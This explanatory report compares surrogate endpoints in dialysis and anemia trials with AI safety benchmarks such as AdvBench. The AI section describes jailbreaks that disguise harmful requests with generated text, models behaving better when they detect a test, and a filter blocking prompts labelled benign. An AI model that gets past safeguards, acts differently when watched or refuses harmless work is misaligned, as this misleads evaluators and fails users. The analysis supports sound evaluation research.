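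The efficacy endpoint was again lambda light chains, whose removal improved by 11 percent, with an interval from 2 to 20. Albumin fell by an average of 0.04 grams per deciliter, but this estimate was much less precise than Baxter's, with an interval from a fall of 0.29 to a rise of 0.21. The study therefore could not rule out a larger loss than Baxter's trial had allowed, though the comparison is rough because Nipro compared patients with their own earlier results. Four patients had serious adverse events. The study attributed none of them to the dialyzer, but it had no control group, so that conclusion depends on judgment about each case.

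The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the decision as "Substantially Equivalent", which fairly describes what Nipro showed. But the FDA had accepted lambda light chains in 2020 partly because they were easy to measure, and by 2026 their use had become the precedent for the next product. Another company could now cite Elisio-HX, so more dialyzers can be cleared on this marker without anyone learning whether it predicts a benefit.

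### Medicare's higher standard

Medicare, the public insurance program that covers most Americans on dialysis, reviewed Theranova in the same year and was not persuaded. Baxter had asked for an extra payment available only for products that substantially improve patients' care. MedTech Dive reported that Baxter submitted a meta-analysis as evidence of fewer infections, less restless legs syndrome and faster recovery after sessions. Medicare replied that the studies were too small, found no significant effect or had no control group. The evidence on infections included a study of 20 patients. Medicare also worried about the loss of albumin, because patients with low albumin die earlier.

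The two decisions are consistent because the FDA had to decide whether Theranova's probable benefits outweighed its risks, while Medicare had to decide whether patients did well enough on it to justify paying more.

Clinics widely adopted high-flux polysulfone membranes in the 1990s, before the HEMO trial reported its results in 2002. One dialysis company advised Medicare not to repeat that experience. The company overstated the result when it said the trial had found high-flux membranes no better than low-flux ones, because the confidence interval included a 19 percent reduction in deaths. Analysts at the bank UBS doubted that Baxter would pay for the randomized trials Medicare wanted.

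Medicare has since become stricter about the evidence it requires for extra hospital payments too. Devices in an FDA program for promising technology used to qualify for these payments without separate proof that they improved care. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) reports that Medicare is ending this arrangement, which did not cover dialysis clinics. According to Becker's Spine Review's *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments*, one commenter cited analyses of such devices in outpatient care, in which half of the primary endpoints were surrogates. Manufacturers objected that they could not gather evidence of clinical improvement before the payment period ran out.

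### What the guidelines recommended

The main American guideline comes from KDOQI, a program of the National Kidney Foundation. Its 2015 update, *Hemodialysis Adequacy*, recommends "biocompatible, either high or low flux hemodialysis membranes" and grades this 1B, a strong recommendation based on evidence of moderate quality.

It is unclear what evidence on biocompatibility supported that grade. The literature search for the *KDOQI Clinical Practice Guideline for Hemodialysis Adequacy* (2015) covered publications from 2000 onward, but nearly all the trials of membrane material in long-term dialysis came before then. The evidence review for the guideline, *Timing of Dialysis Initiation, Duration and Frequency of Hemodialysis Sessions* (2015), compared membranes only by flux. It reached the same conclusions on deaths as the 2012 Cochrane review of flux, rated that evidence moderate in quality,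 and warned that few trials were large enough to study mortality.

An earlier draft of the National Kidney Foundation's *Update of the KDOQI Clinical Practice Guideline for Hemodialysis Adequacy* (2015) had recommended biocompatible high-flux membranes. The final version dropped the preference for high flux, which large trials had tested, and kept the biocompatibility requirement, which the reviewers had not examined. By then the requirement probably seemed too obvious to check, since hardly anyone still used the alternative. John Daugirdas, one of the group's two chairs, had written in 1996 that the case against unsubstituted cellulose was weak.

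For acute kidney failure, the international group KDIGO was more cautious. Its 2012 guideline suggests biocompatible membranes with a grade of 2C, a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence. According to the reasoning reproduced on QxMD, a medical reference site, KDIGO accepted the Cochrane finding of no established advantage, but noted a trend toward fewer deaths with synthetic membranes when trials compared them specifically with Cuprophan. It also considered modified cellulose acceptable.

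Judged by the evidence on deaths, the grades are therefore the wrong way round. The recommendation is strong for long-term dialysis, where the trials of material had recorded very few deaths, and weak for acute kidney failure, where researchers had done most of the work comparing deaths between materials.

In *Renal replacement therapy in adult and pediatric intensive care*, a panel of French intensive care specialists reached "strong agreement" among themselves that Cuprophan "should probably not be used" in acute kidney failure. They considered the trials inconclusive but called avoiding Cuprophan prudent.

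Other European guidelines concentrate on flux. In 2010 the European Renal Best Practice group weakly recommended high-flux membranes even for lower-risk patients, partly because they lower beta-2 microglobulin. The UK's Renal Association recommended high-flux dialyzers in 2019 for patients with little remaining kidney function (grade 1B). Its guideline summary has no recommendation on biocompatibility itself, but the association advises clinics to keep a range of dialyzers for patients who have immune reactions.

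### How Cuprophan disappeared

Cuprophan disappeared gradually, without an FDA ban. In the 1990s, enough patients in the American registry were still treated with it for Hakim and colleagues to compare it with other membranes. By about 2001, few patients with acute kidney failure were treated with it, and manufacturers eventually stopped making it.

Concern about complement activation was one reason synthetic membranes replaced Cuprophan, but high-flux dialysis would probably have displaced it anyway. Chen and colleagues list larger pores, higher water permeability and better waste removal among the advantages of synthetic membranes. A clinic that wanted to remove more middle molecules usually bought a synthetic dialyzer and got lower complement activation as well.

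High-flux dialysis first required machines that control water removal precisely. The FDA sets the boundary between conventional and high-permeability dialyzers at 12 milliliters of water per hour for each millimeter of mercury of pressure. At that rate, a pressure error of 10 millimeters of mercury over a four-hour session removes an extra 480 milliliters. With the smaller Theranova model, which passes 48 milliliters, the same error would remove nearly two liters, enough to make a patient's blood pressure collapse. Once clinics had these machines, they had little technical reason to keep using low-flux membranes.

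Cuprophan's main advantage had been its lower price, but the difference shrank as manufacturers expanded production of synthetic dialyzers and their prices fell. American clinics could also reuse a dialyzer, which spread its cost over several sessions. Manufacturers had reasons to encourage the switch to synthetic dialyzers. In 1996 Fresenius, a leading maker of polysulfone dialyzers, combined its dialysis business with the largest American chain of dialysis clinics, so it supplied many of its own clinics.

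Synthetic dialyzers are milder for most patients, but *A Study on the Safety and Efficacy of an Innovative Hydrophilic Dialysis* (2025) notes that a small percentage cannot tolerate them, and that manufacturers have brought back cellulose triacetate, a modified cellulose, as an alternative.

### Was the switch justified?

A doctor choosing a membrane in the 1990s had good reasons to avoid Cuprophan. Synthetic membranes might have saved lives, and no trial had shown that they increased mortality. A new material can introduce a new danger, as AN69 did, but doctors could avoid that danger once they knew about it.

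KDIGO also cited acute reactions to the older membranes (low blood pressure, low oxygen and fever) and pointed out that the Cochrane review of acute kidney failure did not examine such effects. This argument is strongest for severe reactions, because the trials in long-term dialysis had shown no clear difference in everyday symptoms.

The price of a dialyzer matters because money spent on it can't be spent on other care. In a hypothetical example, a synthetic dialyzer costs $5 more per session, or $750 per patient each year. If it lowers an annual death rate of 24 percent by a relative 8 percent, it prevents about two deaths per 100 patients each year, at roughly $39,000 per death prevented. Most health systems would consider that a bargain. If it prevents no deaths, the clinic spends $75,000 a year per 100 patients on better blood test results and perhaps fewer reactions. The KDOQI draft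 raised this concern about high-flux membranes. American clinics receive a fixed payment for each treatment, so using a costlier dialyzer for everyone could take money from something more useful.

An ordinary trial of the switch was impractical, as its defenders can also point out. To record the 4,500 deaths needed to detect an 8 percent reduction, researchers would have had to follow roughly 10,000 patients for two years, and no company would have paid for that. But American clinics were changing membranes anyway, and the national registry already recorded deaths, so researchers could have randomly chosen which clinics switched first. This would have required more patients, because patients at the same clinic resemble each other, but following them would have cost little. Once almost nobody used Cuprophan, such a trial was no longer possible.

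The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, made the broadest criticism of the regulator's role. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) argued that 510(k) cannot be a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as companies only have to show equivalence to an earlier device. Nobody had systematically assessed the devices on sale in 1976, so a chain of equivalent products could lead back to one with little evidence behind it. The report recommended replacing 510(k) with a system that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterward.

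The FDA replied that it did not think the 510(k) process should be eliminated but was open to proposals for improving it. AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, rejected the report's conclusions and defended 510(k)'s safety record. The committee had not claimed that devices on the market were generally unsafe.

The criticism is partly right for dialyzers. The FDA requires much more than a comparison on paper, and its toxicity and bench tests can catch many dangerous products. But showing that a new dialyzer is as good as an older one does not show that either helps patients live longer than a cheaper alternative would. Requiring a survival trial for every new dialyzer would block small improvements that could never justify the trial's cost. Routinely tracking deaths by dialyzer model after sale is a more promising remedy. It might reveal a fault like the one in the Althane dialyzers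 sooner, though confounding would make it less reliable for detecting small differences in survival, as in the registry studies.

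## Hemoglobin targets and hemodiafiltration: two dialysis treatments tested against deaths

The trials of membrane material recorded too few deaths to show whether improving a marker had saved lives. Much larger trials tested two other treatments for people with kidney disease. Epoetin, a drug for anemia, raises hemoglobin, and dialysis patients with higher hemoglobin tend to live longer. But using the drug to aim for near-normal levels did not help patients live longer and probably killed some of them. Hemodiafiltration removes more middle molecules than ordinary dialysis and seems to reduce deaths.

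### Anemia drugs and the hemoglobin target

Healthy kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. People with failing kidneys make too little of it and become anemic. The FDA approved epoetin, a manufactured version of the hormone, in 1989. Most American dialysis patients were taking it by 1998, when *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease Receiving Hemodialysis*, a commentary on the first large trial, appeared. Doctors used epoetin to correct the anemia only partly. They tracked either hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, or the hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. A normal hematocrit of 42 percent corresponds to a hemoglobin of about 14 grams per deciliter (g/dl).

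Doctors had good reasons to aim for higher hemoglobin. In observational studies, patients with a hemoglobin of about 11 to 13 g/dl lived longer than those at 9 to 10, as Strippoli (2010) notes in *Effects of the dose of erythropoiesis stimulating agents on cardiovascular events*. A higher target also made biological sense, because the heart has to pump more blood when each liter carries less oxygen, and its muscle thickens over the years.

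The Normal Hematocrit Cardiac Trial tested the idea in 1,233 dialysis patients with heart failure or coronary artery disease. Besarab and colleagues (1998), in *The Effects of Normal as Compared with Low Hematocrit Values in Patients*, randomly assigned 618 of them to a target hematocrit of 42 percent and 615 to 30 percent. In the 42 percent group, 183 patients died and 19 had a nonfatal heart attack, compared with 150 and 14 in the 30 percent group. The relative risk of death or nonfatal heart attack with the higher target was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9. The investigators stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit.

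The published interval makes the evidence of harm look weaker than it was. With 366 events, an ordinary 95 percent interval around 1.3 would run from about 1.06 to 1.6, which excludes 1. The investigators' interval is wider because it allows for their repeated looks at the data during the trial, each of which increased the probability of finding a difference by chance. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) added data that the original paper had left out and reports a meta-analysis combining the trial with eight later ones. Across all nine trials, higher targets led to more blood clots and more deaths.

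| Trial | Patients | Higher target | Comparison | Deaths, higher target and comparison | Relative risk of the main outcome (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit (1998) | 1,233 on dialysis | Hematocrit of 42% | Hematocrit of 30% | 183 and 150 | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.9) |
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 not on dialysis | Hemoglobin of 13.5 g/dl | Hemoglobin of 11.3 g/dl | 52 and 36 | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74) |
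| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 not on dialysis | Hemoglobin of 13 g/dl | Placebo | 412 and 395 | 1.05 (0.94 to 1.17) |

The main outcome in all three trials combined deaths with other events, which in CHOIR were heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for heart failure. According to *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, the CHOIR investigators had designed the trial to detect a 25 percent reduction in this combined outcome. Instead, 125 patients with the higher target died or had one of the other events, compared with 97 with the lower target, and the investigators stopped the trial early. The relative risk of death alone was 1.48 with the higher target, but the confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 2.27. CHOIR's weaknesses were that doctors and patients knew which target each patient had, and that slightly more of the patients with the higher target had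 high blood pressure or past bypass surgery when they enrolled.

TREAT was larger and used a placebo, so neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting the drug. It enrolled people with type 2 diabetes, kidney disease and anemia, and tested darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative of epoetin. Patients on placebo received darbepoetin only if their hemoglobin fell below 9 g/dl. Deaths and cardiovascular events were about equally common in the two groups, and the confidence interval makes a benefit of even 10 percent unlikely. But 101 patients on darbepoetin had a stroke, compared with 53 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.38 to 2.68). The one clear benefit of darbepoetin was that fewer patients needed a blood transfusion, 297 compared with 496 on placebo.

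### Why a good predictor made a bad target

Besarab and colleagues found that in both of their groups, patients with a higher hematocrit died less often, but the group with the higher target had more deaths. Both can be true because a patient's hematocrit depends partly on how ill the patient is. Inflammation makes the bone marrow respond poorly to epoetin, so inflamed patients tend to have a low hematocrit even at high doses, and they also tend to die early.

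Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose half of all patients are inflamed, and 30 in 100 of them die each year, compared with 10 in 100 of the others. Overall, 20 in 100 die. Now suppose a larger dose of epoetin raises everyone's hemoglobin somewhat but adds 3 deaths per 100 patients. The rates become 33 and 13, and the overall rate rises to 23. Patients with high hemoglobin still die much less often than those with low hemoglobin, so anyone who looked only within the treated group would conclude that raising hemoglobin was saving lives.

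This explains why the expected benefit did not appear, but not why there was harm. The harm may have come from thicker blood clotting more easily. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, clots blocked the blood vessel or graft that connects the patient to the dialysis machine in 39 percent of patients with the higher target and 29 percent of those with the lower target. Epoetin itself may also do damage at high doses, and patients needed about three times as much of it to reach the higher target. Strippoli noted in 2010 that no randomized trial had yet separated the effect of the dose from that of the hemoglobin level, and described a planned trial comparing fixed high and low doses. The higher target also slightly reduced the amount of urea that dialysis removed, though HEMO suggests that a small change in dialysis dose matters little.

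In March 2007, the FDA responded to CHOIR by adding a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the labels of these drugs. The warning covered deaths and cardiovascular events at hemoglobin targets above 12 g/dl. Later that year, the FDA added a recommended range of 10 to 12 to the labels for kidney patients. In June 2011, after TREAT, it removed that range because no trial had identified a target or dose free of the added risk. Under the new labels, doctors should consider treatment only when hemoglobin is below 10 g/dl and use the smallest dose that would reduce the need for transfusions. For patients on dialysis, they should reduce or interrupt the dose as hemoglobin approaches 11.

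The aim of treatment therefore shifted from a blood test result to avoiding transfusions. This matters to patients directly, and TREAT had shown that the drug could achieve it. British practice changed less. The *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* still has clinics audit how many patients have hemoglobin between 10 and 12 g/dl. It also reports that quality of life improved in Besarab and colleagues' trial, but adds that such gains from higher targets fade over time.

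### Hemodiafiltration

Large molecules diffuse slowly, so ordinary hemodialysis removes them poorly. Hemodiafiltration adds convection, in which pressure pushes many liters of water out of the blood through a high-flux membrane and the water carries dissolved molecules with it. A molecule's size matters less for convection than for diffusion, if it fits through the pores. The machine replaces nearly all of the water with sterile fluid, usually after the blood has passed through the filter. The dose is the convection volume, the total amount of water filtered in a session.

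CONVINCE (2023) is the largest completed trial to compare hemodiafiltration with high-flux hemodialysis. It enrolled 1,360 patients at 61 centers in eight European countries. Their doctors expected all of them to reach a convection volume of at least 23 liters. After a median of 30 months, 118 of the 683 patients on hemodiafiltration had died (17.3 percent), compared with 148 of the 677 on hemodialysis (21.9 percent). The relative risk was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.93. At face value, hemodiafiltration prevented one death for every 22 patients treated during the trial.

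The result is less certain than the published interval suggests. With 266 deaths, the usual approximation gives an interval from about 0.61 to 0.98, and a plain comparison of the death counts gives a P value of 0.03. The published P value of 0.005 comes from a model that, like the one behind the published interval, also adjusted for differences between centers. *Haemodiafiltration versus high-flux haemodialysis* (Battaglia, Shroff and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement by European kidney specialists, reports that CONVINCE has a fragility index of three, meaning that the result would lose statistical significance if three patients' outcomes changed. The trial also enrolled fewer than the planned 1,800 patients, and about half as many died as expected. A trial that small can easily overestimate a benefit.

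*Haemodiafiltration versus haemodialysis for kidney failure*, by Vernooij, Hockham and colleagues, provides better evidence about the size of the effect. It combines the individual records of 4,153 patients from CONVINCE and four earlier trials. In the combined data, 23.3 percent of patients on hemodiafiltration died, compared with 27.0 percent of those on hemodialysis, a relative risk of 0.84 (0.74 to 0.95). Because the data include more than 1,000 deaths, this estimate is much more precise than CONVINCE's. It also depends less on a single trial. Without CONVINCE, the relative risk would be roughly 0.87, with an interval that just about reaches 1.

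### Patient selection, fluid volume and causes of death

To filter 23 liters in four hours, the machine has to draw blood quickly through a good access point, which healthier patients are more likely to have. In CONVINCE, 82 percent of patients had a fistula, a surgical connection between an artery and a vein that gives the best flow. Battaglia and colleagues put the share at about 60 percent among new patients in the European registry. CONVINCE's patients were also younger.

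This selection limits whom the result applies to, but the comparison is still fair because CONVINCE selected patients before randomly assigning them. Those assigned to hemodialysis were just as able to reach 23 liters. By chance, slightly more of the hemodialysis patients had diabetes or coronary disease, which may explain a little of the gap in deaths.

Two of the earlier trials, one Turkish and one Spanish, have a more serious problem. They dropped about 10 percent of the hemodiafiltration patients after random assignment because their blood flow was too low, but kept similar patients in the hemodialysis group. They also stopped following many people who left the study (39 percent of all patients in the Spanish trial) and counted them as alive. CONVINCE lost track of only 30 patients. The pooled analysis could use later follow-up for the Spanish patients, but Battaglia and colleagues point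 out that pooling cannot undo selection built into a trial.

Researchers have also tried to check the result through target trial emulation, which applies a trial's rules to existing registry records and adjusts for differences between the groups. *Effect of high dose haemodiafiltration versus high flux hemodialysis on mortality* (2026) used the Australia and New Zealand registry, where CONVINCE would have excluded 69 percent of the patients. The emulation compared 1,721 people on hemodiafiltration with 4,836 on hemodialysis and found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.83 to 1.09). A European emulation with nearly 20,000 patients found 28 percent fewer deaths with hemodiafiltration, according to Renal Interventions' *Lower mortality risk seen with hemodiafiltration compared to conventional high-flux haemodialysis*. The two studies used similar methods, but their results differ on whether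 there is much benefit, so neither should count for as much as the randomized trials.

It is less clear whether increasing the convection volume prevents deaths. Vernooij and colleagues found that the risk of death fell steadily as the volume rose, and took this as a sign that the benefit depends on the dose. But no trial randomly assigned patients to different volumes. Patients with good blood vessels reach high volumes and would probably live longer on any treatment, just as patients without inflammation reach a high hematocrit. Within Besarab and colleagues' groups, the risk of death also fell as hematocrit rose, and that pattern was misleading. The trend Vernooij and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that raising patients' volumes from 20 to 25 liters would save lives.

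Of the 30 fewer deaths with hemodiafiltration in CONVINCE, 16 were from infections, including Covid-19, and only 6 were cardiovascular. Heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events, fatal or not, were slightly more common with hemodiafiltration. Researchers had expected the treatment mainly to protect the heart. The larger pooled analysis fits that expectation better, with 22 percent fewer cardiovascular deaths, as medwireNews reported. The breakdown by cause in CONVINCE is less reliable than the total because the doctors who judged the causes of death knew which treatment each patient had received, and the pandemic made the causes harder to judge.

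Nobody has shown that hemodiafiltration works by removing middle molecules. It also cools the blood, which may keep blood pressure steadier during sessions. A British study, STITCHED, was designed to compare these explanations, but its funder withdrew support after pandemic delays. *Understanding possible differences between haemodialysis and haemodiafiltration which affect survival* (2026) reports that the team had to destroy its blood samples without analyzing them.

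Judged by blood tests alone, high-dose epoetin, high-flux dialysis and hemodiafiltration would all have looked successful. In trials that counted deaths, their results differed. High hemoglobin targets probably increased deaths, high-flux dialysis made no clear difference to total deaths in HEMO and MPO, and hemodiafiltration probably prevents some deaths in patients who can reach high volumes. A reduction in deaths of about 15 percent is a more reasonable expectation than the 23 percent found in CONVINCE.

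### MOTheR and H4RT

The Spanish trial MOTheR, presented in June 2026, compared hemodiafiltration with Theranova, the dialyzer that the FDA had authorized largely because it removed more light chains. Many more clinics could use Theranova, because it works on ordinary dialysis machines and needs no replacement fluid. The trial followed 533 new dialysis patients for up to three years. Its lead investigator, Patricia de Sequera, described the results in HCPLive's *Expanded Hemodialysis Offers Alternative to Online Hemodiafiltration* (2026). The rate of deaths and cardiovascular events on Theranova was 0.87 times the rate on hemodiafiltration.

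MOTheR was a non-inferiority trial, testing whether event rates with Theranova were more than 25 percent higher than with hemodiafiltration. Theranova met that margin for deaths and cardiovascular events combined but narrowly missed it for deaths alone (P = 0.062). The margin is also generous. If hemodiafiltration cuts deaths by 16 percent, the death rate on ordinary dialysis is about 19 percent higher (1 ÷ 0.84 = 1.19). A dialyzer no better than an ordinary one could therefore fall within the margin, though the comparison is rough because the margin also covers nonfatal events.

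Fresenius Medical Care, which has a commercial interest because it sells hemodiafiltration machines, responded that MOTheR had not matched CONVINCE's evidence on mortality. On this point it agrees with de Sequera, who said the trial was too small to settle the question of deaths alone. De Sequera has disclosed ties to both Fresenius and Vantive, the former Baxter business that now makes Theranova.

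H4RT, a British trial, is a larger test of hemodiafiltration. It randomly assigned 1,553 patients to high-volume hemodiafiltration or high-flux hemodialysis and follows them through routine health records. Enrollment ended in September 2022, and in August 2026 the STITCHED researchers described H4RT as in its final analysis. The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *A study comparing a form of haemodialysis* (2017), lists a main outcome that combines deaths from causes other than cancer with hospital admissions for cardiovascular events or infections.

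That choice could make the result hard to interpret. In CONVINCE, patients on hemodiafiltration died less often but had slightly more nonfatal hospital admissions, 998 compared with 895. If the same happens in H4RT, the admissions could hide a real reduction in deaths. The H4RT result to compare with CONVINCE will be deaths from all causes, a secondary outcome.

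## AI safety benchmarks: what a clean result says about harm

Deaths on dialysis are common enough to count in a large trial. The worst harms from AI are much rarer, and a model that answers a few hundred test prompts without failing may still cause them. How reassuring a clean result should be depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

### How AdvBench works

AdvBench is a widely reused set of 520 harmful requests that Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023 with a paper on getting around models' safeguards. Each prompt is a short instruction asking for help with something like malware, fraud, weapons or disinformation, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). That review calls the prompts hand-curated, but *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports that an "uncensored" language model wrote them. Both may be true if Zou's team picked from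 the model's output. The team alone decided which requests counted as harmful and did not report whether other people agreed.

To run the test, a developer sends each prompt to the model and passes the replies to a scorer, which marks each one as a refusal or a failure. The simplest scorers search for stock phrases of apology, while many newer ones are language models that judge the whole reply. The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by 520. In red-teaming, people or programs acting as attackers reword or disguise the requests, and testers report the attack success rate instead. A stricter scorer will find more failures in the same replies, so a harm rate depends on both the model and the scoring rule.

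The refusal may come from a separate filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a run of 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A filter blocked 794 prompts before they reached the model, and the model itself refused 790. Outside labelers had marked 517 of the blocked prompts as benign. A developer could therefore change the refusal rate a good deal by changing only the filter.

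### What 520 refusals are worth

Kaur (2026), of APIsec Research Labs, calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how far a clean result should change our minds. Kaur compares the possibility that a model gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000 with the possibility that it does so for 1 in 2,000. Safety reports often claim an improvement of about this size.

If a model fails at rate p and the prompts are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 520 prompts:

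riskier model: 0.999⁵²⁰ = 0.594

safer model: 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 0.771

likelihood ratio = 0.594 ÷ 0.771 = 0.77

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is the riskier one, divided by its probability if the model is the safer one. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the safer model. A ratio of 0.77 is weak evidence, because both models would probably have passed. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of the riskier one only from 50 to 44 percent.

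The same clean result is strong evidence when the harm is ten times as common. A model that fails 1 time in 100 has a 0.5 percent chance of a clean result, compared with 7.4 percent for one that fails 1 time in 200.

| Failure rates compared | Likelihood ratio, no failures | Chance it is the riskier model | Likelihood ratio, one failure | Chance it is the riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 1.54 | 61% |
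| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 7% | 0.15 | 13% |

The percentages assume even odds before the test. In the bottom right of the table, a single failure also favors the safer model. A model that fails 1 time in 100 would average 5.2 failures in 520 prompts, and one that fails 1 time in 200 would average 2.6. One failure is fewer than either average and fits the lower one better. With 520 prompts, this happens whenever the riskier rate is above about 1 in 375.

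This makes one of Kaur's main claims a little misleading. She describes a clean result as "outweighing" a single failure when the harm is common, which in her comparison means a riskier rate above about 1 in 750. That description is fair between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. Above 1 in 375, both results are evidence for the safer model, so the clean result has nothing to outweigh.

The number of prompts needed grows as the harm gets rarer. When the safer model fails half as often as the riskier one, the approximate number for a clean result with likelihood ratio τ is

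prompts needed = −ln τ ÷ (0.5 × p)

where p is the riskier model's failure rate. Cutting the odds tenfold (τ = 0.1) takes about 460 prompts at 1 in 100, 4,600 at 1 in 1,000 and 46,000 at 1 in 10,000. How low τ should be depends on the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model would cost 100 times as much as a needless delay, someone starting from even odds should want a ratio of 0.01, which doubles all of these numbers.

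The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and she treats 100,000 as a practical upper limit. She concludes that developers can learn a lot from benchmarks about common harms but very little about rare ones, for which they need other kinds of evidence. Rare harms can still add up, since a model that fails once in 10,000 harmful requests will produce about 100 harmful replies to a million of them.

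Whatever the harm, a developer with a clean result on 520 prompts can still claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate on prompts like these is below about 1 in 174. By the same arithmetic, a clean result in the FDA's 12-patient dialyzer studies could not rule out a reaction in about one patient in five.

Comparing two models is even harder. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model fails 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the old one. The developer would need about 4,700 prompts for each model, according to the formula used earlier for trials in acute kidney failure. Kaur estimates that a test with 520 prompts per model would have a 23 percent chance of detecting the improvement, even with a more lenient one-sided test.

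Skilled red-teaming can provide much more evidence per attempt. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a team can break 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean replies to match that at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team can also break 85 percent of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a procedure informative. Developers would have to try the procedure on a model they know to be unsafe and one they know to be acceptable, and Kaur finds that they almost never report even the first result.

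### Duplicates, real requests and disguises

Kaur sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a test. The test needs enough data, its prompts must represent the requests the model will receive, and good behavior on those prompts must generalize to others. AdvBench has problems with each of these conditions.

Many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-copies, so they provide less data than 520 distinct prompts would. *HarmBench* (2024), a later benchmark, counts only 58 distinct harmful behaviors in AdvBench. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that more than 45 percent of the prompts are nearly identical to others. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11 percent are unique, compared with nearly 94 percent in an equally large sample of school math problems. The figures depend on how researchers measure similarity, and *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*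 kept 360 of the prompts after removing duplicates. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a practitioner complains that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. The paper adds that people who reuse a dataset rarely challenge its definitions of harm.

In the extreme case where a model treats every version of a request alike, the 520 prompts amount to only 58 independent trials. The likelihood ratio for a clean result at 1 in 100 then rises from 0.07 to 0.75, so evidence that looked strong becomes about as weak as it was at 1 in 1,000. The failure rate that the developer can rule out rises from 1 in 174 to about 1 in 20.

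The truth is probably somewhere in between. Kaur gives a standard correction for it:

effective number of prompts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between a model's replies within a group. With 58 groups of about nine and a modest ρ of 0.1, AdvBench has the weight of about 290 independent prompts. That is below the 460 needed for a tenfold change in the odds at 1 in 100, although Kaur counts AdvBench as large enough. (The correction is only approximate when failures are this rare.)

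Developers seldom publish the information readers need to make this correction. When Anthropic tested Claude 2 in 2023, it sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one reply worse than a standard refusal. Readers cannot tell from this how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

On the second condition, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions, which is unsurprising because few people ask a chatbot for malware. A comparison with real attackers' requests would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. OpenAI can draw on its own traffic, and reports that GPT-6 Astra was safer than its predecessor on difficult requests from production use and human red-teamers.

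Even an enormous test may provide no information about harm in use if its prompts aren't representative. For example, a model that gives dangerous answers only in a language the test leaves out could pass a million prompts in English and fail constantly in a country where people speak that language.

AdvBench's history illustrates the third condition. In 2023, safety-trained models refused nearly all of its prompts when testers sent them undisguised. Zou's team then added automatically generated text to the prompts, and more than 80 percent of these attacks succeeded on some models. Refusals of the plain prompts were a poor predictor of how the models would respond to the disguised ones. A model that detects a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use.

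### Safety scores that follow capability

Kaur also borrows the rule from surrogate endpoint theory that a proxy must predict the real outcome in the population of interest. Prentice went further and required the surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect. A safety score cannot do this if it rises for reasons other than safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for one such reason. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71 percent. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score did. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. All safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

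| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

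For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely follow general capability. A developer could then train a larger model and present its higher "safety" score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Capability confounds these comparisons, as flux confounded comparisons of membrane material. A new model is usually both more capable and more carefully trained, as a new dialyzer often had both a milder surface and larger pores. A higher ETHICS score is therefore weak evidence of whether the safety training worked. The improvement can still be real, because a model with fewer misconceptions will misinform fewer people whatever the reason. But the increase in capability also gives the model more of the dangerous knowledge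 that WMDP tests for, so total harm could rise or fall.

The criticism does not apply to jailbreak tests. More capable models did slightly worse on them, if anything, though with 26 models a correlation of −0.28 could easily be due to chance. The problem with a clean result on a set like AdvBench is mainly the amount and kind of evidence it provides, not that it measures capability instead of safety.

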